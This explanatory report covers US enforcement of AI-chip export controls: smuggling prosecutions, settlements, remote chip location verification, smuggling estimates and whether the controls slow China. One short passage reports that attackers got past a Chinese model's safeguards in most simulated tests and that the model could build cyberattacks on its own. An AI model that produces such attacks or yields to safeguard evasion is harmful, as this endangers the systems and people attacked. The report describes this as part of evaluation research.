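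The two other men charged in that investigation had not been convicted as of December 2025, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong had workers relabel Nvidia chips with the name of a fake company. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, of recruiting people to inspect the chips, agreeing to tell them not to mention China, and discussing a false story to get detained goods released. Yuan could face 20 years in prison, even though the allegations against him are mostly about helping with other people's shipments.

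In Florida, the buyer was Janford Realtor, which had never completed a real-estate deal, according to prosecutors cited in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names the defendants as two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. The figures for payments and chips come from Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*. One defendant, Brian Raymond, was allegedly a supplier who received $2 million from Janford, according to Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. Selling to a front company inside the United States can therefore also lead to a charge if prosecutors can show that the seller knew where the chips would go.

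### The Super Micro case

The New York case is much larger. Its defendants include Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw, a manager in Taiwan named Steven Chang and a broker named Willy Sun had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went on to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

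When the manufacturer's compliance team came to count the servers in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed it thousands of non-working replicas. Prosecutors say some of the same replicas were later presented at a Commerce Department inspection.

On November 12, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. EconoTimes reports that he must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty, as Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported in April. He is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, which told reporters it had cut ties with all three men, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

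Officials have also asked whether Nvidia should have been suspicious. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company. The officials argued that OBON's orders needed about 100 megawatts of data-center space, which it didn't have, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers operating. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a red flag. That's fair for startups in general, since companies often buy hardware before a building is ready. But the warning signs BIS published in May 2025 include a customer that can't show it will have enough power, so a seller would at least have had to ask about OBON's power supply.

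### The two California cases

In the other March 2026 case, the seller questioned who was involved in the order. Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026) reproduces much of the government's account. In October 2023, Tommy Shad English allegedly ordered 750 servers on behalf of a Thai company and signed a certification that they weren't going to China. He paid more than $20 million toward the order in January 2024. When he asked the seller to add Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly to an email thread about its compliance review, the seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied. After that, the seller would have had trouble claiming it had no reason to doubt the certification.

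In the Los Angeles case, prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, of sending servers to Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 and then on to China, where the buyers included the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that he allegedly used false paperwork to name destinations that didn't require a license. Since November 19, 2026, shipping such servers to Malaysia or Singapore has required a license unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent. A smuggler using the same route would now have to lie to BIS in an application, claim American ownership, or ship without a license.

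All five cases depend on intent. The false labels, contracts and certifications help prosecutors prove intent, because an exporter who thinks a shipment is legal has little reason to disguise it. The cases are therefore little guide to how a jury would treat a company that merely ignored a warning sign.

The prosecutions have also produced few sentences so far. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The statutory maximum for an export conspiracy is 20 years. Prosecutors have also had setbacks. EconoTimes reviewed five cases and mentions a ruling that excluded key evidence in one of them.

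Other countries have started bringing their own cases. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips had entered China.

### Settlements with large companies

Cadence Design Systems sells software and equipment for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. It had supplied about $45 million of hardware, software and technology to a front for China's National University of Defense Technology, one of the organizations BIS had restricted in 2015 over nuclear-related supercomputers.

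Cadence's case depended on what its employees knew. A sales manager in China had told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive." Staff also hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance department. The company still had to plead guilty because US law generally attributes to a company what its employees know and do in the course of their work.

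Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chipmaking machines, settled with BIS in February 2026 for about $252 million. BIS said that after SMIC was added to the Entity List in December 2020, Applied Materials supplied it with ion implanters, which add impurities to silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied Materials did part of the assembly in Massachusetts, sent the machines to its South Korean subsidiary for more work, and then shipped them to China without a license.

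The settlement was civil, so BIS didn't need to show that anyone had acted willfully. Yet the penalty was the statutory maximum, twice the value of the shipments. GlobalFoundries, which had also shipped to a listed affiliate of SMIC, paid less than 2% of its maximum, partly because it had made a data-entry error and reported it. The settlement still shows that a company without a criminal conviction can pay more than one with a conviction.

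The hard-drive maker Seagate agreed in April 2023 to pay BIS $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei. It had kept selling them, about $1.1 billion worth, after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule for Huawei in 2020 and Seagate's competitors stopped. Seagate had taken the position that the rule didn't cover its drives, and the case shows the risk of relying on a company's own narrow reading of a complicated rule.

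Business Today reports that in the November statement the government described an 18-fold increase in export-control penalties compared with the Biden administration. The government must have been comparing something narrower than total penalties, perhaps an average or a particular period. Seagate's penalty came during the Biden administration, and 18 times that penalty alone would be $5.4 billion, while the Cadence and Applied Materials penalties together come to less than $400 million.

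BIS had announced no penalty against TSMC by early 2026 for the dies that ended up in Huawei's processors.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-center company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Investigators suspect that it diverted some of them to China. As of early December 2026, Megaspeed faced no publicly announced charges, and it says it complies with US export controls.

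According to the two departments' joint statement, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore officers inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

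The case drew national attention in November 2026, when news organizations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang. He acknowledged being unfaithful to his wife and resigned on November 12, according to ITWeb's *Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia CEO*. The board reinstated him on November 23. US intelligence agencies reportedly suspected that Alice Huang had links to China's Ministry of State Security. China denies this, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

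At a Senate hearing on December 3, Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer" and said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. He also denied sharing sensitive information with Alice Huang. A year earlier, he had told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion." When senators asked about that interview, he said Nvidia's investigations at the time hadn't led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

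Huang testified that he believed Nvidia hadn't sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That leaves the legal question open, because under the EAR awareness of a high probability of diversion is enough, and an employee's knowledge can count as the company's even if the chief executive doesn't share it. Huang also testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had stopped sales to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. BIS expects a seller with an unresolved red flag to stop sales. An investigator would care more about what Nvidia's staff knew before June 2025, while they were still approving orders.

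According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" after a closed session with House members. Lawmakers also said that Teter had contradicted Huang in a separate session. These are politicians' descriptions of private testimony and don't establish willful blindness in the legal sense.

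The Trump administration is investigating Nvidia's customer, but it also supported Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia's CEO. President Trump called his intervention in the reinstatement "very important" and said his administration had assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no national security concerns, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

### Megaspeed's place on the Entity List

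On the day Huang returned, BIS put Megaspeed and six companies it linked to Megaspeed on the Entity List. Reuters reported in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) that the six included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. BIS can list a company without a conviction, so the listing isn't a finding that Megaspeed broke the law.

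Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, argued that the listing would have no effect because BIS didn't attach one of the stricter foreign direct product rules, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). He has a point about foreign-made products that aren't otherwise subject to the EAR. But the AI-chip version of the rule already covers 3A090 chips wherever TSMC's customers send them, so an Entity List requirement should apply to an H100 bound for Megaspeed. The omission probably matters more for weaker chips and ordinary equipment.

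Senators from both parties asked why the listing had taken so long, since BIS had inspected Megaspeed 17 months earlier. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* notes that BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025. It cites earlier Reuters reporting that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with China. If that reporting is right, the delay was at least partly deliberate, and a bigger budget wouldn't have prevented it.

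### Releases to foreign employees

Deemed-export cases are few, and most ended in small fines. In 2014 Intevac, a California maker of equipment for hard drives and semiconductors, paid $115,000 to settle charges that included giving a Russian employee access to controlled drawings. BIS said the access had continued after the company realized it needed a license. In 2004 Lattice Semiconductor paid $560,000 in a case that involved both shipments to China and releases of technology to Chinese nationals.

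Criminal cases are rarer. Suntek Microwave, a small California company, pleaded guilty in 2004 to training Chinese employees in controlled manufacturing technology without licenses. It had also illegally shipped the finished components to China. Its former president went to prison for about a year.

The best-known prosecution came under the State Department's weapons rules. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from an Air Force project on drones. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. University staff had warned him beforehand, so he could not easily argue that he had misunderstood the rules.

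These cases suggest that an employer who makes an honest mistake about one engineer faces a modest fine at most, while one who continues after a warning risks a much heavier penalty. They don't show that most companies comply, because a conversation in a laboratory leaves no customs record, as a shipment of servers would, and BIS usually has to rely on a disclosure, a former employee or an application that reveals earlier access. For AI chips, the exclusion in § 742.6 leaves few license requirements to violate, though that could change as more designers work with gate-all-around transistors, which the exclusion doesn't cover.

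### US persons who only provided services

None of the five smuggling cases is about services alone. Even Yuan, who allegedly arranged inspections and cover stories, is accused of conspiring to export hardware.

Prosecutors have pursued Americans for providing services alone, but the prominent cases were brought under other laws. Virgil Griffith, a cryptocurrency researcher, went to Pyongyang in 2019 and gave a talk on how blockchain technology could help North Korea. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate sanctions and was sentenced to more than five years in prison. In 2021, three former US intelligence and military employees agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution for hacking work they had done for a company in the United Arab Emirates. The case against them was based partly on their lack of a State Department license to provide defense services.

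An engineer repairing machines at a Chinese chip plant is harder to prosecute. The witnesses and maintenance records are in China, and prosecutors would have to show that she knew the work was unlawful. In practice, § 744.6 has worked mainly through employers, who withdrew American staff within days in 2022. The engineer's chance of prosecution looks low, but she could lose her job over the rule, and she would be within reach of US authorities whenever she came home.

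### BIS's inspectors and budget

BIS has roughly 500 to 600 employees to enforce these rules and the controls on every other dual-use product. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. Prosecutors say that in a few weeks the Super Micro defendants diverted hardware worth more than twice the 2026 budget.

Outside the United States, BIS relies on about a dozen export control officers posted at embassies and consulates. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, who study chip smuggling, wrote in 2023 that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS also sends agents from the United States for some inspections. In recent years it has carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, in which an official visits a buyer to check whether the goods are there and being used properly. These checks cover everything BIS licenses,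 including machine tools and aircraft parts, so only some are of AI data centers. In China, officials need the Commerce Ministry's cooperation to make a visit.

More inspectors would help, but the Super Micro allegations show how little inspectors can learn from a visit. An inspector who counts boxes in a warehouse can't easily tell whether the machines work, and the chips can be moved the next day.

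The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Rewards suit smuggling cases well because warehouse workers and sales staff often see things that BIS can't. But the bill would also require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of each credible report, which would add work for the same small staff.

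### How location verification works

A cheaper way to check on chips is to verify their location remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most discussed method, which measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

Modern Nvidia data-center chips contain a secret cryptographic key that can prove a chip's identity. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a fresh challenge. The chip signs it with its key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

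**Maximum distance in kilometers = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2**

If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's response within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. It could be in a data center in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from Singapore, but not in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, because the fastest possible response from there would take 45 milliseconds.

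A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows, so the chip can appear farther away than it is, but not closer, unless someone extracts its key and uses it to reply from somewhere else. The replicas in the Super Micro case would have failed this test because a non-working server has no key to sign with.

A slow response may come from a congested network, and a chip that doesn't respond may be broken or disconnected, so either result is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling. The method is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometers from China, so a landmark there would need to receive a very fast response to rule out a site on the Chinese side. The method can't detect remote use at all, because a chip in Malaysia that serves a developer in Beijing is still in its approved location.

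### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. The original text would make the Commerce Secretary require location verification on covered chips within 180 days, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with their products. The Commerce and Defense Departments would study further security mechanisms and could require some later, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*.

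The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the bill was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It wasn't yet law then. If the President signs it at the end of December and the 180-day deadline survives, chipmakers would have until about the end of June 2027 to comply.

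Supporters argue that a few landmark servers could check far more chips than BIS's inspectors could visit. They add that much of the technology already exists. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. The bill's backers also think it could let BIS loosen some controls, because the original text asks Commerce to recommend ways to ease exports to more countries.

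Nvidia's objection in 2025 was mainly about trust. It wrote that its chips have no back doors or "kill switches" and shouldn't have them, because a built-in means of outside control would give hackers a target. Chinese regulators had summoned the company that July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, partly because of American proposals to track chips. A data center in Brazil or the Emirates might also hesitate to buy hardware that sends information to Washington, and might consider Huawei's instead.

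The objection about kill switches doesn't apply to measuring a delay, which gives nobody the power to turn a chip off. It applies more to the mechanisms that the two departments would study next, since the original bill doesn't rule out stronger ones. Foreign buyers' distrust is a real problem, but Washington could reduce it by publishing the verification software and letting a trusted third party run the landmark servers, so that officials learn only which chips have failed a check.

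A bigger weakness is that the original text applies to chips before their export, so it wouldn't automatically cover the large number already abroad. Nvidia could extend verification to many of those with a software update, but an operator with something to hide would have little reason to install it.

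## Do the controls achieve their purpose, and what do they cost?

The controls can hold back China's military or AI industry only by leaving Chinese organizations with less computing power than they would otherwise have. There is fairly good evidence about how much computing power they have, but much less about how far the shortage has slowed China's AI companies, and even less about how far it has slowed China's military.

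### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Researchers have to use the cases that come to light to estimate how many chips are smuggled into China. The best-known early estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of China's computing power for training AI.

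The research group Epoch AI later extended the count through the end of 2025. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations (about 282,000 H100-equivalents), reduced that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely annual volume of each (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips), and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The first method gives about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

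The two methods share some evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. The servers that reporters found on sale in China in 2025 may be the ones that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted.

The first method also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the about 136,000 Nvidia processors the company imported and the about 86,000 Nvidia counted at its sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI allows that none of the missing chips may have reached China. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling, and that range alone can change the total eightfold.

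Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Mismatches can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country, but this one is very large. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records. It counted only chips that the documents named, so it thinks the real volume is almost certainly higher.

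### China's share of the world's computing power

According to Epoch AI, the alleged cases equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. That puts the legal supply at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's low, median and high estimates of smuggling gives these totals:

| Smuggled | China's total | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
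| 290,000 | About 1.5 million | 19% |
| 660,000 | About 1.9 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million | About 2.8 million | 57% |

So smuggling may have supplied anywhere from a fifth to more than half of China's AI computing power, which is a serious failure of enforcement. Even so, the median estimate of China's total would be only about 8% or 9% of the world's stock. Using customs records, Epoch AI found that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China made itself, and 72% in the United States.

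These figures count only chips located in China. They understate the computing power available to Chinese companies, which also rent chips abroad.

### Huawei's output

China could make up the difference with its own chips if it could produce enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

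Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS has controlled since December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory and about a third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese factories supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. With only that supply, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This is probably the clearest case of a chip control working as intended. However, the H100-equivalent measure leaves out memory speed and software, and Huawei is more competitive at linking large numbers of chips together.

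Others are more optimistic about China's prospects. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, predicts that China will stop depending on foreign AI processors in 2027 or 2028. It cites Huawei's AI processor revenue, which it says rose from $340 million in one quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The later figure looks high compared with those in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, which cites a Financial Times report of $7.5 billion for all of 2025 and an expected $12 billion for 2026. With either set of figures, the revenue shows that Huawei is selling everything it can make to customers with few alternatives, but not that its chips are catching up.

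Training AI models on Chinese chips is still hard. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

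Chinese companies trail by months rather than years, despite having much less computing power. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best models whose weights anyone can download and identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched each one's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

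Other tests show longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. That difference matters because developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen.

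These figures also compare downloadable models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with downloadable weights, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford. A lag can therefore reflect a company's choices as well as its hardware. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real American lead could be larger.

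### What would the gap have been without the controls?

Whether the controls have worked depends on how the current gap between US and Chinese AI compares with the gap that would exist if China could buy whatever chips it wanted. Nobody can observe that second gap, so a small gap today does not prove that the controls have failed, although it is often taken as proof.

The controls have almost certainly made a large difference to how much computing power China has. In 2023, Nvidia told investors that China and other countries affected by the controls had accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-center revenue. As a rough estimate, if Chinese buyers took 20% of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would receive about 4.6 million H100-equivalents that year, which is five times what Huawei will make and more than double the median estimate of China's whole stock at the end of 2025. The true number might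 be lower because other buyers would compete for those chips.

The effect on models is harder to work out because the controls have had so many gaps. Swanson and Tobin report in *Did US tech control failure spur China’s AI leap?* that DeepSeek's founder said the company had acquired at least 10,000 A100s by 2021, before the controls existed. Chinese companies then bought H800s legally for about a year, imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, and rented chips in Southeast Asia. They developed the models that trail by three months with access to all these chips, so those models provide little evidence of what tighter controls would do.

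Chinese developers have probably also narrowed the gap by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese companies. The White House accused Moonshot of using both restricted Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its own changes in the model's design. If the accusation is true, the gap is small partly because Moonshot benefited indirectly, through Fable, from American computing power, which chip controls can't prevent.

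The Remote Access Rule may be a better test. Moonshot relies heavily on chips rented overseas. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing that access entirely could stretch the time between its major releases from the usual six months to 12 or more, and that capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall. The same person thought Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has since tried to rent more computing power in Europe, although the rule covers data centers there too.

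This is one anonymous forecast about a worst case, and the timing makes it hard to separate the rule's effect from other causes. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 when the rule had barely taken effect, and a source blamed the delay partly on better defenses against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation mainly slow updates to existing models, while limits on computing power affect the huge initial training runs behind new flagship models. By that reasoning, a late Kimi K4 would be better evidence of the rule's effect than a late update to K3.

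Scarcity probably helped China to some extent by forcing its engineers to be efficient, as some people argue. That efficiency reduces what the controls achieve, but it doesn't make them counterproductive. An efficient method still gets more out of a large number of chips than a small one, and when DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could use them too.

The controls can also affect customers in ways that benchmark scores don't measure, because companies need chips to answer users' questions as well as to train models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections in 2025, and suggested that releasing weights openly lets Chinese companies rely on other people's hardware. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic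 combined. Lower prices and other business conditions may explain much of that gap, but a shortage of chips could also contribute.

### Have the controls slowed China's military?

A military laboratory doesn't need hundreds of thousands of chips. A cluster of H100s as large as the one DeepSeek used to train V3 would be about 0.3% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power. The Chinese military can very likely get a few thousand chips if it wants them badly enough. The controls are better suited to limiting the size of China's whole AI industry, which affects the military indirectly through the models and services it can use.

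In cybersecurity, that indirect effect hasn't caused much delay. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. Attackers got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Barry's separate comparison also found a gap of about half a year.

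Washington has also approved sales that are in tension with the controls' military rationale. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data showing that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China in six months, out of 3.4 million requested. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, they included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as backed by China's military. Companies on that list account for more than 30% of the approved chips. A company's listing doesn't show that its chips would serve the military, and the license terms forbid military use, though BIS would struggle to check compliance.

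### What do American companies lose?

Nvidia said the April 2025 restriction on the H20 would cost it $5.5 billion, according to The Independent's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales*. The company later reported a charge of $4.5 billion. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has described China as a $50 billion market that the controls closed to American companies, though he has an obvious interest in a high estimate.

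When TSMC can't make enough AI chips for everyone, Nvidia can sell other customers much of what China would have bought, so its total sales fall by less than its sales to China. CNAS (2026) reports that company leaders consistently name factory capacity for AI chips as the limit on how fast they can expand. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had few other buyers for the stock.

China's government also caused some of the losses by discouraging H20 purchases. In July 2026, the head of BIS told Congress that shipments under the H200 licenses had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

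Export controls also hurt less prominent companies. In a 2024 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, borrowing and employment fell. The study covers export controls generally, so only part of these losses came from the AI-chip rules.

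The cost of compliance is harder to estimate. Some of it is lost sales, because a small reseller may stop selling to a country rather than investigate each buyer. Even Nvidia seems to have done this. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that it had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, although the new rule requires a license for only some of those shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Bloomberg reporting that the rule has left data-center capacity unused in Asia, which is a cost to the region's operators.

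### Foreign researchers

The United States has a lot to lose if the controls drive foreign researchers away. MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute, found that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States.

For now, the deemed-export exclusion for AI-chip technology prevents most of this burden, and the rest falls mainly on narrower groups, such as newly hired Chinese engineers who work on gate-all-around transistors.

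General suspicion may affect researchers more than any particular license does. In a survey of about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent, which Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72% said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey mainly concerned the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that ended in 2022. Its results shouldn't be counted as an effect of the chip rules, but they show how researchers might respond if BIS ended the exclusion.

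### The argument for keeping chips from China

Supporters think computing power is the one important ingredient of AI in which China is clearly behind. China has plenty of engineers and electricity. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, says every chip sold to an adversary is one fewer for American companies. It also says DeepSeek's chief executive has called the chip controls the biggest barrier to Chinese progress.

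Huawei's production figures and Moonshot's worries support the case for the controls. So does the shortage of factory capacity, at least for chips that American buyers want. Chinese models have nonetheless stayed within months of the leaders. Supporters can reply that the leaks should be closed, and Nvidia has recently begun requiring customers to use software that tracks its chips, according to KIOS. But supporters can't use every small gap as a reason for tighter rules and every large gap as proof that the rules work. They should say what result would change their minds. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips and still releases a competitive K4 on schedule, that ought to count against their case.

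### Would selling more chips keep China dependent?

Huang and other business figures close to President Trump draw the opposite conclusion. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO Under Trump Pressure* summarizes their view that selling China good American chips weakens its incentive to learn to make them and keeps Chinese programmers working with Nvidia's software. The point about software is the best part of the argument. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them. Zhipu and DeepSeek are now working with Huawei to improve its systems, which they would have less reason to do if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

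But China kept supporting Huawei even while Chinese companies were importing billions of dollars' worth of H20s, and officials steered buyers away from the H20 when it later returned to the market. Beijing evidently doesn't want to depend on American chips, whatever Chinese companies would prefer. Sales of American chips are also unlikely to reduce Huawei's output soon, because memory supply limits that output, not demand.

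The added computing power would be large and immediate. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the 879,000 approved chips would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's entire production in 2026. In return, the United States would get a Chinese dependence on American chips that China is trying to end.

### Do the controls make the rivalry worse?

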